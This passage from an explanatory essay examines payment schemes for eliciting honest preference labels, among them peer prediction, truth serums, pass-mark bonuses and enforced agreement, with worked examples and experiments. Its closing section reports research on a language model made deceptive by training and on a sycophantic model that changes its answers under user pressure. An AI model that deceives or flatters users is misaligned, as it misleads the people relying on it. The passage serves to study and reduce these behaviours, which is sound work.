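For preference labels, this scheme can entrench projection. Suppose 70% of raters favor long answers and label accordingly, but the user has a 60% chance of preferring the short one:

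| Label | Chance of matching a random rater | Chance of matching the user |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 70% | 40% |
| Short | 30% | 60% |

If raters are paid $1 for matching another rater, one who correctly works out that the user probably wants the short answer earns 40 cents less on average by saying so. As raters learn this, more of them will choose "long". Once all of them do, they agree perfectly, but their accuracy has fallen from 46% to 40%.

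The scheme also discourages raters from using special knowledge. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognizes an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because her partner probably won't know the species. A rater who once worked on a software help desk may know that people who paste in a broken formula want the corrected one first. If she doubts that other raters know this, she has a reason to ignore it.

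Agreement payments can encourage honesty when raters project their own views onto others. Lehmann cites work by Carvalho and colleagues showing that people will report their own view if they wrongly assume that most others share it. But if that view is their own preference, the developer collects raters' preferences, even if it asked raters to predict what users prefer.

### Peer prediction

When raters are paid for agreeing with each other, those who expect to be in the minority can expect to earn less by answering honestly. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, give the example of a customer who dislikes a product with an excellent reputation. He may reasonably believe that he got a bad one and that most buyers are satisfied, so he would expect to earn more by giving it a good review.

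In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a way to pay such people for honesty, called peer prediction. A rater's pay depends on how well her label helps to predict another rater's label, not on whether the two match. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, describe a version for labels with two options. Applied to preference labeling, it has four steps:

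1. The developer works out how likely a second rater is to say "short" when the first has honestly said "short", and when the first has honestly said "long".
2. The rater gives her label.
3. The developer turns her label into a forecast of what a randomly chosen second rater will say.
4. The developer scores that forecast against the second rater's label, using a proper scoring rule.

Suppose that 25% of honest labels are "short". When one rater thinks the user wants the short answer, there is a 40% chance that another rater does too. When the first rater thinks the user wants the long answer, that chance is 20%. Saying "short" therefore commits the rater to a forecast of 0.4, and saying "long" commits her to 0.2. With the quadratic score, her expected payments are:

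| What the rater thinks the user wants | If she says "short" | If she says "long" |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Long answer | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Honest answers pay better in both rows, even though the rater in the top row expects most others to disagree with her. Under a simple agreement payment, she would have expected to earn 0.40 for "short" and 0.60 for "long".

However, honesty is a rater's best strategy only if other raters are honest too. If everyone always says "long", everyone earns 0.96, compared with an average of 0.82 when everyone is honest. A rater who answers differently from the others earns only 0.84. Kong and colleagues prove that with two options, a carefully chosen scoring rule and a small change to the scheme can make honesty pay more than any other stable pattern of answers. The developer still has to know how raters' honest labels are related, which is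 hard to learn without first collecting honest labels.

Shared taste is a more serious problem for preference labeling. The theory assumes that each rater has one private observation, which she reports or misreports. A real rater has two, what she likes and what the user seems to want, and the developer can't tell which her label reflects. As in the earlier illustration, raters hired from the same pool may agree more when they all label by their own preferences than when they all predict the user's. A scheme that rewards predicting colleagues may therefore pay raters more when they all project, because what a rater likes is a better guide to her colleagues' tastes than what the user seems to want.

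Faltings and colleagues propose a simpler formula, the peer truth serum. It pays a rater only when their label matches another rater's, and divides the payment by how common that label is. If 25% of labels are "short" and 75% are "long", a match on "short" pays 1/0.25 = 4, and a match on "long" pays 1/0.75 = 1.33. Suppose a rater thinks the user wants the short answer, and estimates a 40% chance that the other rater chose "short" and a 60% chance that they chose "long". The rater then expects 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for answering "short" and 0.6 × 1.33 = 0.8 for answering "long". The developer needs to know only how common each label is overall, but here too, raters can earn as much from a shared taste as from shared evidence about the user.

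### Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Prelec proposed a scheme that doesn't require the developer to know anything about the labels in advance. Bayesian truth serum asks each respondent for her own answer and for the percentage of respondents who will give each answer. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, present Prelec's formula. For a respondent who gave answer *k*, it is:

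score = ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here x̄ⱼ is the share of respondents who gave answer *j*, ȳⱼ is the geometric mean of all respondents' predictions of that share, yⱼ is this respondent's prediction of it, and α is a positive weight.

The part before the plus sign is the information score, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose that 60% of respondents choose answer A, but the average prediction was 70%. The remaining 40% choose B, for which the average prediction was 30%. Then:

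- Everyone who chose A gets ln(0.6/0.7) = −0.15.
- Everyone who chose B gets ln(0.4/0.3) = +0.29.

B earns more although fewer people chose it.

The part after the plus sign is the prediction score, which rewards accurate predictions of the shares. With α at 1, a respondent who predicted 60% for A gets the maximum score of 0. One who predicted 70% gets −0.02, and one who predicted 90% gets −0.31.

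The information score rewards honesty if people treat their own view as evidence about others' views. Suppose a rater prefers the short answer and therefore estimates that 40% of raters do. She expects those who prefer the long answer to estimate only 20%, so she expects the geometric mean of the predictions to be about 26%. Because she expects "short" to be more common than raters predict, she expects an information score of about +0.4 for saying "short" and about −0.2 for saying "long".

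The scheme therefore relies on the reasonable kind of projection that Krueger and Clement describe. A rater who thought her taste was no guide to other people's would expect the same information score for either answer. If she took her taste as evidence that others disagreed, she could expect to gain by lying.

The scheme also doesn't quite give an AI assistant's developer what it needs, because respondents predict what other respondents will say. If the respondents are paid raters, a truth serum that works perfectly gives the developer honest labels of the raters' own preferences and accurate predictions of other raters' preferences, but nothing about users. The developer could recruit users as respondents. But once users have answered, the developer can pay raters directly for predicting those answers, and Lehmann recommends direct comparison with the truth whenever it is available.

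A related method that Prelec and colleagues proposed later might be more useful. It chooses whichever answer is more common than the crowd predicted, even if that answer is in the minority. Suppose raters are asked "Which would this user prefer?" and 60% say "long", but on average they predicted that 70% would. "Short" is more common than predicted (40% against 30%), so the developer would label the short answer as better. This could correct a shared taste if the raters who recognize what the user wants also know that most of their colleagues will miss it. If they don't know this, the method could instead replace a correct majority label with a wrong one.

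Prelec's guarantee of honesty also assumes a very large group. Many labeling projects use only three raters per pair, so one rater's answer changes the share choosing each response by 33 percentage points. Mytsyk and colleagues cite a later version by Witkowski and Parkes that works for small groups choosing between two answers, which would suit most preference labels.

### Bonuses with a pass mark

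Companies often pay a fixed bonus to workers whose score passes a threshold, which makes budgets easier to manage. But the threshold can reward dishonest reports even when the scoring rule alone would reward honesty. Suppose a rater believes a probability is 0.7 and earns a bonus only if her quadratic score on one check is at least 0.95. An honest report scores at most 0.91, so it can't earn her the bonus. If she reports 0.9, she has a 70% chance of scoring 0.99 and earning it.

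Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, address this problem for schemes that compare raters with one another. Earlier schemes guarantee that honesty gives the highest average score if other raters are honest. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues require that honesty also give the best chance of reaching any threshold:

P(score ≥ t when honest) ≥ P(score ≥ t under any other strategy), for every t

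A scheme that meets this condition rewards honesty under any payment formula in which a higher score is worth more to the rater, such as payment in proportion to the score or a bonus for scoring above a pass mark.

The peer truth serum doesn't meet the condition. With the numbers above, an honest rater and an honest colleague both say "short" on 10% of items, and her average payment is 1.2. If she says "short" every time, she matches him on 25% of items, and her average payment falls to 1.0. But matches on "short" earn the top payment of 4. If the developer gives a bonus only for a top payment, saying "short" every time makes her two and a half times as likely to get the bonus.

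One solution is a lottery in which a rater's score sets the chance of winning a prize. This restores the incentive but adds luck, which makes it harder to tell careful raters from careless ones by their results. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues reduce the luck by splitting the items into several groups, running a lottery for each group and averaging the results.

They also propose a scheme for labels with two options, called enforced agreement. The developer sets a target number of each label in advance, then randomly flips any excess in a rater's work before measuring agreement. If the target is 50 of each and a rater says "long" 80 times in 100, the developer flips 30 of those labels. Someone who says "long" every time has half her labels flipped at random, so she gains nothing by matching the majority's taste. Among the two-option schemes that meet their condition, this one responds most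 strongly to a rater's effort relative to the noise in her score.

For preference labels, however, these protections depend on how the developer records the choices. Developers usually record whether the rater chose the first or second answer, and they randomize the order. Raters who always choose the longer answer then produce about equal numbers of "first" and "second", so enforced agreement flips almost none of their labels. They also agree with each other every time. Correlated agreement, an older scheme that subtracts the rate at which two raters' labels match on different items, has the same weakness. These raters would average 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while careful raters who agree on 80% of items would average only 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The theory doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the other rater is honest.

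Recording the choices as "longer" and "shorter" would remove the advantage of this particular strategy. But the developer would have to guess which tastes raters share, and would penalize raters if users did prefer long answers most of the time.

A developer with check items can pay raters in proportion to their average performance instead of setting a pass mark. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared proportional pay and a pass-mark bonus with an ideal in which the developer could observe a rater's quality directly. Quadrupling the number of check items cuts the shortfall from that ideal to a quarter with proportional pay, but only to a little under half with a pass-mark bonus. Liu, Cai and colleagues add that proportional pay gives the developer less control over exactly how careful raters are.

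### Experiments with paid respondents

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes for rewarding honest answers that nobody can verify. He found limited and generally weak evidence that they affect honesty, and he doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business, mainly because they are complex. A payment formula can't motivate someone who doesn't understand how her answers affect her pay, and few raters would work out how the logarithms in Prelec's formula affect theirs.

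In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao and colleagues report an experiment that is especially discouraging for peer prediction. As Kong and colleagues describe it, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk were honest more often when they received a flat fee than when they received peer-prediction payments. Lehmann cites the same experiment as evidence that respondents can collude to raise their rewards. Kong and colleagues note that the task took almost no effort, so flat-fee workers had no reason to shirk. Gao and colleagues also told workers only what the payments were, without explaining that honesty would pay if others were honest. A developer could explain this, but raters can also work out that they would all earn more by giving the same answer.

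Simpler schemes have done better. Lehmann's review describes an experiment in which Karger and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,284 people recruited through Prolific to one of three payment conditions for ten forecasting tasks. Some had no incentive for accuracy, some were scored against the truth, and some were told that they would earn most by predicting the forecasts of people with a strong forecasting record. Those paid to predict the skilled forecasters were significantly more accurate than those without an incentive. Lehmann also describes a study of forecasts about unlikely events, in which Atanasov and colleagues found that scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts improved accuracy about as much as scoring them against the truth with a quadratic rule.

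These results suggest a compromise for developers with few first-party ratings. They could use those ratings to find a small group of raters who predict users well, then pay the other raters for accurately predicting that group's labels. The other raters would have a reason to think about what a good judge of users would say, and the rule takes one sentence to explain. However, they would learn to copy any tastes the selected raters share. The forecasting experiments also concerned events, which may have little to do with a person's own wishes, whereas a rater's liking for long answers is harder to separate from her guess about whether a user would like them.

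### The same payments as training signals

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents truth serum and agreement payments as ways to get truthful feedback for preference training. Recent experiments have used such schemes to reward AI models instead of paying people.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to score models' answers. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading another's. The second model's score is the improvement:

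score = ln P(answer 1 | answer 2) − ln P(answer 1)

An honest, informative answer should help the expert predict what others will say. Earlier training had made a model with 8 billion parameters deceptive. Training it further on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers restored most of its lost truthfulness, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters.

Mytsyk and colleagues used Bayesian truth serum to make a model less sycophantic. For each true-or-false question, they sampled a group of answers from the model, along with predictions of how the group would answer, and rewarded each response using Prelec's formula. After training, the model changed its answer under pressure from a user 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. When the researchers removed the prediction score, training no longer made the model less sycophantic. Peer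 truth serum, which doesn't use predictions, also worked, but two versions of truth serum designed for small groups did not.

Neither paper tests whether people project less when a developer pays them this way. The respondents were models, and the researchers wanted truthful answers, not predictions of what a particular user would like. Mytsyk and colleagues point out that their method draws out the model's own belief, which may be wrong.
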